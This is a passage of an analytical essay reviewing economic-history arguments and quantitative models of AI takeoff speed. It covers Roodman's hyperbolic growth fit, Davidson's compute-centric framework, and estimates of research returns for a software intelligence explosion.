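Ben Garfinkel, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are too poor to establish whether growth had sped up much by the time of the industrial revolution. If it hadn't, there might have been a long, irregular period of slow growth followed by a single transition to the modern rate. A hyperbola could fit that history fairly well without being useful for predicting the next century.

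Much evidence supports his complaint about the data. The first two figures in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart. Historians have often copied or adjusted one another's population estimates, so agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate. One database puts the uncertainty at 100% either way for 10,000 BCE, 75% for 1 CE and 25% for 1700. For many of the years in his series, Roodman also had to estimate income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. This assumption makes average income fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

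Roodman tested how much this matters by lowering the whole series in proportion to its uncertainty, which cuts the oldest figures by nearly two thirds and barely changes the modern ones. The median explosion year moved from 2047 to 2050, and raising the figures in the same way moved it to 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all run in one direction, but Garfinkel's objection is about the shape of the curve between ancient times and 1700, where errors that vary from century to century could create or hide an acceleration.

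Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong hypothesis. Garfinkel rejected the claim that the growth rate was proportional to output, or p = 2, but Roodman pointed out that any p above 1 leads to a singularity. He also objected that no one can say which curve fits better without a statistical model of the errors, which Kremer had and most of the literature lacks. Another participant in the discussion added that a theory with three separate growth modes has more parameters to choose, so any particular version of it should start with a lower probability.

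Garfinkel and Roodman disagree less about the industrial revolution than this suggests. Garfinkel's preferred alternative to the hyperbola is that growth in each era was a "hard-to-characterize mess" below some upper limit, and that climate and human evolution explain most of the changes in population before farming. Roodman agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, as the low probability of nineteenth-century growth under his model suggests, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are all in the past. But he pointed out that episodes do not guarantee stability, since Hanson's model consists of them and predicts an even more abrupt change.

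Garfinkel's objection seems to me to rule out treating 2047 as a forecast. It is weaker against the claim that growth could accelerate again, because that claim can be based on a mechanism instead of a fitted curve.

### How AI could restore the loop

In Kremer's model, more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. But people in richer countries now have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra researchers as it once did. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that the steady growth since about 1880 is therefore unsurprising, because the theories that explain the earlier acceleration predict no further acceleration once extra output stops increasing the population.

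Supporters of the explosive view think AI could restore the feedback from output to the number of researchers. If an AI system can do a researcher's job, a company can use its revenue to add researchers by buying more chips. The cost of building and running AI researchers then limits their number, as the cost of food limits population in Kremer's model, but new ones don't take twenty years to grow up. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* makes a broader version of the argument, in which AI lets capital substitute for labour throughout the economy, so more capital produces more output, which can buy still more capital.

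A common objection is that this result depends on a very exact assumption. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* raises this objection about the exponent on the inputs that investment can increase, where 1 is again the borderline between finite growth and infinity. On this view, forecasts of an explosion follow trivially from the value the modeller chooses for that exponent.

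That is a good reason to distrust the infinity, but improvements in technology make the borderline less narrow than it sounds. In an example by Roodman, the economy can explode even though natural resources are fixed and the exponents on capital, population and education add up to only 0.9, because investment also pays for better technology. Steady output is unstable in this example unless β is at least 10, and the US data that Bloom and colleagues used imply a β of about 4 in Roodman's equation. Roodman makes the opposite complaint about conventional models, that they produce steady growth only because economists assume some important input grows at a fixed rate.

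Instability can also lead to decline. When Roodman let economic activity use up natural resources, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. His model assumes that inventions spread instantly. Delays in adopting them would keep output from becoming infinite, though it could still become enormous.

Twelve thousand years of economic data do not show when AI could restore the feedback loop, so the date again depends on the capability gap, which the historical models were able to leave out.

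## Davidson's model: the compute between partial and full automation

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, centres its forecast on the capability gap, which it measures in effective compute. Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), defined takeoff as the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, and his median estimate was that developers would cross this gap in about three years.

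A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the physical repair. Each task counts in proportion to the wages people earned from it in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if firms could profitably adapt their work to use the AI within a year and there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does the task. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to labour, so automating 20% of tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

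### What full automation requires

Davidson based the end point on a 2020 report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, known as "Bio Anchors". Cotra used comparisons with biology and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that makes the economy grow about ten times as fast, if algorithms stayed as they were in 2020. Her estimate was a very wide probability distribution, with a median of 10^35 operations and a 10% chance that training would take more computation than evolution had. Davidson raised the estimate tenfold, to a median of 10^36, because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build. The largest training run by mid-2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 300 billion times fewer.

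Cotra got a date by projecting that spending on the largest training run, the computation a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms would each double about every two and a half years. Together, these trends increase effective compute by a factor of 2.3 a year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. At that pace, it takes 29 years to get from the largest run of 2022 to 10^35 operations, which gives a date of about 2051. This calculation ignores a later slowdown in spending, but its result is close to Cotra's median of about 2050.

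Both numbers are estimates, since nobody has trained such a system, and the comparison with brains is weak evidence of how efficiently a given algorithm learns. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one forecaster preferred a median of about 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. About two thirds of that distribution lies between 10^29 and 10^35, so even someone who accepts the approach can be unsure by a factor of a million.

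The training compute needed for full automation also depends on how long AI can think about each problem. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 answers to a maths problem and choosing the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. Anyone able to afford a 10^36-operation training run would have enough chips to run an enormous number of AI systems, so developers could train a smaller model and let it think for longer. Davidson estimates that this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Including this effect brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

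### From 20% to 100%

The second input is the ratio of the effective compute needed for full automation to that needed for 20% automation. Davidson calls this the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). His best guess is four orders of magnitude, which implies that AI could do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10^32 operations. His full *Takeoff speeds report* describes the gap as the most important and most uncertain input after the training requirement.

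Some of Davidson's evidence comes from AI. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much effective compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more increases of that size, or about five orders of magnitude in total, would take AI from performing 20% of language tasks to performing all of them. He also used projections of future GPT models' benchmark scores, in which the last benchmark to reach 90% needs about four or five orders of magnitude more compute than the first. He reduced this gap to three because training methods had improved, then added two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

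The evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Studies find that people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, and Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase in brain size takes about 24 increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If AI models follow the same pattern, and training compute rises with the square of model size, the gap is two orders of magnitude. This calculation extends a correlation among normal human brains far beyond the observed range. Davidson also points out that AI has very uneven abilities. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do.

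He gave each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between kinds of task | about 5 | 4 |
| Progress within one kind of task | about 5 | 3 |
| Some tasks need training on much longer problems | more than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | about 3 | 2 |
| Human brains and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | smaller, no figure | 4 |

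The weighted average of the five numbers is 4.2, counting "more than 5" as 5. The last row lowers the estimate because firms may find it hard to fit AI into part of a job. If so, they could automate very little until AI can do nearly all of the job.

Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the range as one to nine, and nine is the most that Davidson's other assumptions allow. He thought that a run of 10^27 operations, nine orders of magnitude below 10^36, would not be enough for 20% automation. I would treat four as a reasonable middle value, not an estimate supported by data, because the evidence is mostly analogies, several of which Davidson adjusted by judgement.

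### How the loop works

In the model, investment in AI at first grows about as fast as it did in the early 2020s. Once AI could automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's chips used in the largest training run then triples every year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles about every three years. Research spending also grows faster, at 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software.

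As the largest training run grows, AI passes the compute thresholds for automating more tasks. Davidson derives those thresholds from the gap, using a curve on which each tenfold increase in compute adds more tasks than the one before.

Automated tasks then add research labour. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so research output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). Output rises further if AI does much more of the automated tasks than people used to, but the tasks still left to people limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck, the most that unlimited AI labour could achieve is 1/(1 − x)^3:

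| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The extra research improves hardware and software. Each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about five doublings of computation per dollar and about 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. These numbers are the returns to research, r, and both start above 1. The hardware value is close to the r of about 5 estimated from the history of chip density. But Davidson assumes that r falls steadily to zero as technology approaches physical limits, so the model has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

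Better hardware and software increase the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = money spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

The larger run automates more tasks and the loop begins again. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips.

A simple calculation shows how much this feedback matters. Let x now be the share of tasks that people still do, and suppose that without AI's help x would fall at a steady rate of 1 per unit of time. Going from 80% to zero would take 0.8 units. If progress is instead 1/x times as fast because people concentrate on the remaining tasks, the time is

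∫ x dx, from x = 0 to x = 0.8, which equals 0.32

This is two and a half times as fast. Davidson's simulations gave about the same ratio. In his best-guess scenario, crossing the gap takes 5 years with AI's help and 12 to 14 years without it.

Equipment also limits the gains. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI labour with no extra physical capital would multiply hardware research by about 100 and economic output by only about six. He called his figures for these physical bottlenecks wild guesses. Software research is limited instead by the computing power available for experiments.

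### Three years, give or take a decade

Davidson sampled all the inputs 10,000 times to see how much the answer varied. The median time from 20% to full automation was 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years. These figures count only the runs that reached full automation before 2100. The published *Monte Carlo analysis* puts the chance of that at 89%.

The median is shorter than the best-guess scenario's five years partly because Davidson rejected samples implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. That removed many wide gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. For research tasks alone, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was longer, at 4.3 years, because AI would reach 20% in research earlier, before it had sped up progress much.

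The median date for full automation was 2043. Another account, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 2045 and a crossing time of 3.6 years. The difference between the two accounts is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. Ten years before it, the efficiency of algorithms doubles every 2.9 years in the median simulation. Two years before, it doubles every 1.2 years, and one year before, it doubles about every ten weeks. On this model, an intelligence explosion would therefore become obvious only around 2041 or 2042, after AI had been speeding up research for years. Davidson also expected AI far above human level less than a year after full automation, mainly because AI researchers would improve their own software.

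The training requirement has the largest effect on the results. Davidson repeated the simulation with a median requirement of 10^31 operations:

| Result | Median requirement 10^36 | Median requirement 10^31 |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, 10th percentile | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 80th percentile | 2070 | 2044 |
| Time to cross the gap, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
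| Time to cross the gap, middle 80% | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
| World output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | 74% | 49% |

If full automation requires less compute, it arrives sooner, and the transition from partial to full automation is also faster. The compute gap between the two has to fit between current AI and full automation, so it can't be as wide. Developers would also start crossing it while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, and raising that share is the quickest way to increase effective compute.

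Narrow gaps are especially quick to cross because developers can use a larger share of chips for training. Davidson estimated that this could cover one order of magnitude. Without any help from AI, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years and a gap of four about eight. If the later pace continued, a gap of six would take 12 or 13 years.

Davidson puts the returns to software research, r, at 1.25. He cautiously assumes that the efficiency of algorithms doubles only every two and a half years, although most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. If it doubled every 15 months for the same research spending, r would be 2.5, and crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take about six years instead of about eight, not counting any help from AI. Davidson estimated that faster software progress would bring full automation forward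 by two to five years.

Davidson ranks the training requirement as having the most effect on the crossing time, followed by the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and software returns. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the analysis behind this ranking a "superficial sensitivity analysis". The analysis changed one input at a time, so it could miss combinations that matter. When Astral Codex Ten tried the interactive version, most changes moved the date without removing the acceleration. A severe penalty for parallel work removed it, as did setting all the inputs to their conservative values, even after the two that seemed most important were returned to normal. The conservative version of Davidson's medium scenario takes 27 years to cross the gap, and the aggressive version five months.

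Davidson's own forecast for the transition from partial to full automation had a median of 3 years and a middle 80% of 0.3 to 20 years, a wider range than the simulation's. He put more weight on very fast transitions because he saw about a 6% chance that AI would improve in a sudden jump. He also expected the transition to be generally slower than in the simulation, since the model leaves out the time needed to deploy AI, move workers to new tasks and collect training data.

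### Why a wider gap can bring the date forward

In Davidson's model, a wider capability gap means an earlier date if the compute needed for full automation stays fixed. Partial automation then takes less compute, so AI begins to help with research sooner and its help has more time to add up.

For a simplified example, suppose that effective compute stands at 10^28 and grows by half an order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks. After that it grows two and a half times as fast:

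| Full automation at | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years until 20% | Years to cross the gap | Years until full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2 | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 10^36 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 10^36 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 10^38 | 4 | 12 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

In the first three rows, widening the gap by two orders of magnitude lengthens the crossing by 1.6 years but starts it four years earlier. In the last row, the gap is again four orders of magnitude but the end point is 100 times higher, which delays both the start and the finish by four years. A slow takeoff is therefore compatible with an early date, and Davidson thought that delaying full automation past 2060 would probably require both a high training requirement and a narrow gap.

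Davidson's curve implies that if the hardest tasks need more compute, the easiest ones need less, which no fact about AI supports. He assumed that the distance from 1% to 20% of tasks, in orders of magnitude of compute, is half the distance from 20% to 100%. If 20% needs 10^32 operations and full automation needs 10^36, then 1% needs 10^30. If full automation instead needs 10^38 and the 20% mark stays where it is, the 1% mark falls to 10^29, and investors start increasing their spending earlier. Davidson's own best guess was that the two distances are about equal, but with a wide gap between 20% and 100%, that would have implied that the AI of 2022 could already do more than 1% of tasks.

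The feedback also explains most of the difference between Davidson's date and Cotra's. Starting from the same distribution of training requirements, his model gives a median of 2043, ten years before Cotra's 2053. In his best-guess comparison, help from AI before full automation accounts for about six years of the shift and faster growth in spending for about two.

Cotra later moved her estimate to about 2040, partly because Davidson's model persuaded her. His model then gave a later date than hers, even though it adds an accelerating effect to her method. Astral Codex Ten suggested that at least one of the two estimates still needed to change, and that forecasters may tend to adjust their inputs until the date looks reasonable.

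The wake-up is another weak part of the model. Davidson acknowledged that he had not modelled why companies invest and had used "hacky assumptions" instead. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model keeps the link from effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, but it calculates how much investment is worthwhile at each date, given the future benefits and the extra costs of expanding too quickly. This removes the sudden wake-up, but it assumes that investors look far ahead, which real investors may not do. GATE still needs an assumption about how much compute full automation takes.

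### Can anyone measure a percentage of tasks?

A common objection is that nobody can observe "20% of cognitive tasks", because tasks have no natural boundaries and AI may do one part of a task well and another badly. Davidson agrees that precise measurement would be very hard. But he replies that one could in principle list the tasks people do, weight them by pay and judge which ones AI could take over with limited adjustment. He adds that economists have tried to measure similar things. If that fails, he suggests treating the percentage as an arbitrary scale from the AI of the early 2020s to AI that can do everything.

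I don't think falling back on an arbitrary scale is good enough here. Such a scale can describe steady improvement, but Davidson's model uses the percentage to calculate how much faster research goes. If AI does "50%" of tasks on a scale unconnected to actual work, there is no reason to expect research output to double. His suggestion to measure the percentage roughly is more useful, because even a poor estimate could show that the thresholds are badly wrong.

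Work also changes as AI takes over parts of it. People may move to new tasks that didn't exist in 2020, and AI that can do every 2020 task might not be able to do the new ones. Davidson answers that the model already gives more weight to the remaining human tasks as automation proceeds, so a new task can count as a new use for an old one. Automating one task can also make the next easier to automate by standardising the work around it. Davidson accepts that his model leaves out this effect, and expects that including it would make both very fast and very slow crossings less likely.

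A related objection is that machines have already taken over most of the work people did in 1700 without causing an explosion. Davidson replies that speed makes the difference. In simple growth models, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output per person by at least ten. A tenfold rise is growth of about 0.8% a year over 300 years, but 26% a year over ten years. This answers the objection for partial automation, though it relies on the model's estimate of how fast automation will happen.

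### Where the model would put 2026

Davidson's thresholds can now be compared with some experience. According to Astral Codex Ten, his median scenario puts effective compute at about 10^24 operations in 2022 and has it growing roughly tenfold a year for a while, which puts it near 10^28 in 2026. In the best-guess scenario, AI needs 10^30 operations to do 1% of tasks and 10^32 to do 20%. In 2026, AI should therefore still be able to do less than 1% of the economy's cognitive work, and the wake-up would not come until about 2034. Astral Codex Ten thought in 2023 that this date was far too late.

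In August 2026 Anthropic credited AI with 26% of its research, which fits badly with those thresholds. Davidson assumed that research needs somewhat less compute than other work, but not 10,000 times less. The comparison is rough because the figure comes from one company, and because AI that does a quarter of the work under supervision may not be able to replace people on a quarter of the tasks. Even so, the figure is evidence that Davidson's threshold for partial automation of AI research was too high.

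The effect on the date depends on which input was wrong. Suppose AI reached the 20% mark for AI research in 2026, at about 10^28 operations. If full automation of that research still takes 10^36 operations, the gap is eight orders of magnitude, the top of Davidson's range, and developers would cross it in about 2033 at the speeds in the simplified example. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, full automation takes only 10^32 operations and comes in about 2030. Experience with partial automation gives little evidence about which case is right, because it shows how much compute the 20% mark takes but not how much full automation takes.

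## The software-only model: research returns and fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen if AI closed the capability gap, so that it could do everything human AI researchers do, and the stock of chips then stopped growing. Progress could come only from software, which here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. A feedback loop in which AI improves AI software could run faster than one that depends on new hardware, because new software needs no factory.

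Fixed hardware is a cautious assumption, since companies would probably keep buying chips. Whether progress speeds up without new chips depends on r, the returns to research.

### What r means

Eth and Davidson explain r with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the chips can run only one of them. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, after which the same chips can run two researchers. The table compares a case where each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before with a case where it needs 1.5 times as many:

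| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed (tripling) | Months | Papers needed (1.5 times) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed for each doubling of the researchers is triple the number needed for the last, it grows faster than the number of researchers and progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. If it grows only 1.5 times, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take eight months in total, so the model has a singularity. The borderline between the two outcomes is when the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

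If each doubling of efficiency needs m times as much research as the last, r is ln 2/ln m. So r is 0.63 when the research needed triples each time, 1 when it doubles and 1.7 when it grows by a factor of 1.5.

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly the pace of AI progress in 2025, including gains from hardware. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2.7 months. Both examples assume that researchers never duplicate one another's work.

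In practice, better software also makes AI more capable, and a "doubling" of capability is harder to define. Eth and Davidson count any improvement as a doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. This puts efficiency and capability on one scale, but nobody can measure the conversion directly until AI can do the research.

### Estimates from the history of software

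The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, as with chip density. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this method with regression and with methods that treat progress as partly random. Random jumps matter in practice. The chess program Stockfish improved fairly smoothly from 2013 until 2020, when its developers added neural networks and its efficiency jumped.

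Their estimate for computer vision is the one most relevant to modern AI. For research effort, they counted the people who had published papers touching on both computer vision and deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. For output, they used the fall in the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard. Eth and Davidson report the results for this and four other fields:

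| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the range for computer vision includes 1, and three of the other fields have little to do with deep learning. Eth and Davidson add a very rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general. It comes from dividing the 28% a year by which the typical algorithm for large problems became more efficient by the roughly 7% a year by which the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew.

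The number of researchers may also be the wrong measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues note that one could count only the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and the narrower group can grow much faster in a young field. A count of people also leaves out the growing computing power that researchers used for experiments. A bigger problem is that Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort significantly improved the fit to the data. In those cases the data are consistent with λ being zero, which would mean that adding researchers had no effect.

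More recent figures don't narrow the range much. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast AI algorithms have improved, and report that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Dividing the growth rates gives these values of r:

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | r if staff double yearly | r if staff triple yearly |
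|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024), main training only | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025), all software | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), all software | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), main training, largest models | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), main training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This is the crudest of the methods, and the staff figures include people who do no research. The table still shows that the disagreement comes from the estimates of algorithmic progress, which differ so much that r could be 0.4 or 3.3. The most recent estimate gives the highest values.

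### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

Past values of r also need adjusting for a world where AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the computer-vision estimate and make five changes:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable AI (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
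| Developers improve models after the main training too (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger scale of hardware to find new algorithms for (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Software uses up some of its potential before AI replaces researchers (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 comes from estimating how many extra copies of an AI system would be worth as much as one trained with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments but settled on 2. If the other adjustments are unchanged, r is 1.02 with a factor of 1.7, which is almost exactly on the borderline, and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

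The 9/16 adjusts for another way in which growing hardware may have helped. Each time researchers got much larger computers, they could look for algorithms that work only at the new scale, where the easy ones had not yet been found. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI estimated nine months for the same field. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to larger hardware, though it could have other causes.

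Estimates by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this contribution could be larger. As Cunningham and colleagues report them, the efficiency of small models doubled only 44% as often as that of the largest ones. Using 44% in place of 9/16 would lower r to about 0.9, which is enough to move the central estimate below the borderline. This substitution probably overstates the loss, because an AI company with a fixed stock of chips would still have an enormous stock, and its researchers could keep looking for algorithms that suit that scale.

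Davidson and Houlden also checked r with a second calculation that leaves out gains in capability. They cut 1.4 by up to half, because efficiency in running AI may improve more slowly than efficiency in training it, and then raised the result to account for techniques such as distilling a large model into a smaller one. This gave an r between 1 and 2. The two calculations roughly agree, but both rely on the computer-vision data and on many of the same judgements.

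Eth and Davidson had earlier guessed that r was between 1 and 4 with growing hardware and between about 0.5 and 2 with fixed hardware. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stops growing and people don't deliberately slow progress. Davidson and Houlden used a wider range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, and gave equal probability to equal percentage changes within it. The chance that r starts above 1 is then about 58%, which follows directly from the range they chose.

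### Three years of progress in one

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, research effort R combines AI labour L with computing power for experiments C:

dA/dt = a R^λ A^(1−β), where R = L^α C^(1−α)

A is the level of software and a is a constant. Since L is proportional to A and C is fixed, the equation reduces to the growth law with a growth exponent of 1 + αλ − β. Only labour grows, so r becomes αλ/β. The median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 1.2 and a growth exponent of 1.05.

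As in Davidson's 2023 model, r falls to zero as the technology approaches its limit, here by a fixed amount with every doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden sampled four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
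| αλ, the effect of adding AI labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the jump in pace when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden define the starting point as when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That makes 900 times as much research labour, but in their equation progress is only 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, because some duplicate one another's work, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5.

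Surveys gave similar figures. Five AI researchers estimated that such AI would speed up overall progress by between 2 and 20 times, which Davidson and Houlden converted to an average of 10 times for software alone. Questions about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs, gave an estimate of 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 times, partly because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

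The distance to the limit is the least certain input. A human brain performs perhaps 10^24 operations while growing up and learning a profession, and Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI to replace researchers would take 10^28. Software would then have to improve about 10,000-fold to learn as efficiently as a person. They allow for a further 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold improvement, because people spend little of their lives studying one subject and evolution had to build brains out of slow cells. Most of these factors are guesses, and the combined improvement is far larger than any measured gain in training efficiency.

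Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power have each contributed half of recent AI progress. Three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements. The results below also include a version where AI's help builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once:

| Result | Sudden start | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within one year | 57% | 59% |
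| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 32% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 24% |

They advise taking at most one significant figure seriously. The gradual version gives more extreme results mainly because it begins earlier, when r is higher and software is further from its limit. Fitting ten years of progress into one year generally requires a distant limit and an r that stays high until software gets close to it. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT.

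Most of the speed in a typical run comes from the initial jump. Before AI takes over, software doubles every three months in the model's units, and an eightfold speed-up shortens this to 11 days. With every input at its median, r starts to fall immediately, and no later doubling takes less than eight days. The first year brings more than three years of progress, compared with about two if r is lowered to 0.8, and about one if r stays at 1.2 but the initial speed-up is lowered to 2.

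So whether r is above 1 matters less over the first year than it seems. A forecaster who expects r to be 0.8 and one who expects 1.2 disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion, but both should expect unusually fast progress if AI initially makes research eight times faster.

### Why r does not give a date

Over longer periods r does decide whether growth accelerates, but the date also depends on β and the initial growth rate, k. If r stayed constant, the wait for the singularity would be 1/(β(r − 1)k). Take an r of 1.2 and software that starts out growing at 100% a year:

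| β | αλ | Growth exponent | Wait for the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 6.25 years |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 20 years |

The history of efficiency and effort is mostly useful for estimating r, not αλ and β separately. Davidson and Houlden say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ, so choosing between 6 and 20 years is little more than a judgement call.

The initial growth rate matters even more. Software that doubles every 11 days grows at about 2,200% a year, which would shorten the 20 years to about 11 months.

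These waits begin when AI replaces human researchers, and r can depend on when that happens. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI replaces researchers, the more room software will have left to improve and the more likely an explosion becomes. In their last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by 0.17 for every tenfold improvement in software, and that each tenfold improvement takes about two years. At that pace, r falls from 1.7 in 2024 to 1.2 in 2030 and drops below 1 in about 2032. If AI could replace researchers only after that, their central estimates would imply a fast start followed by a slowdown. The 2032 date is as uncertain as the guess about how far software is from its limit, but if AI replaces researchers late, there could be no software intelligence explosion at all.

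### Can researchers replace experiments?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power as before. Whether this stops the explosion depends on how well thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose that labour and experiments start out equally important, and that only labour grows:

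| Research labour | Research effort if σ = 0.5 (complements) | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

When the inputs are complements, effort never rises above 2, however many researchers there are. When they are substitutes, effort eventually grows almost in proportion to labour. When σ is 1, each doubling of labour raises effort by 41%.

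Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions for a software-only explosion, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, growth explodes when λ exceeds β, as in the model without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume, growth explodes when αλ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

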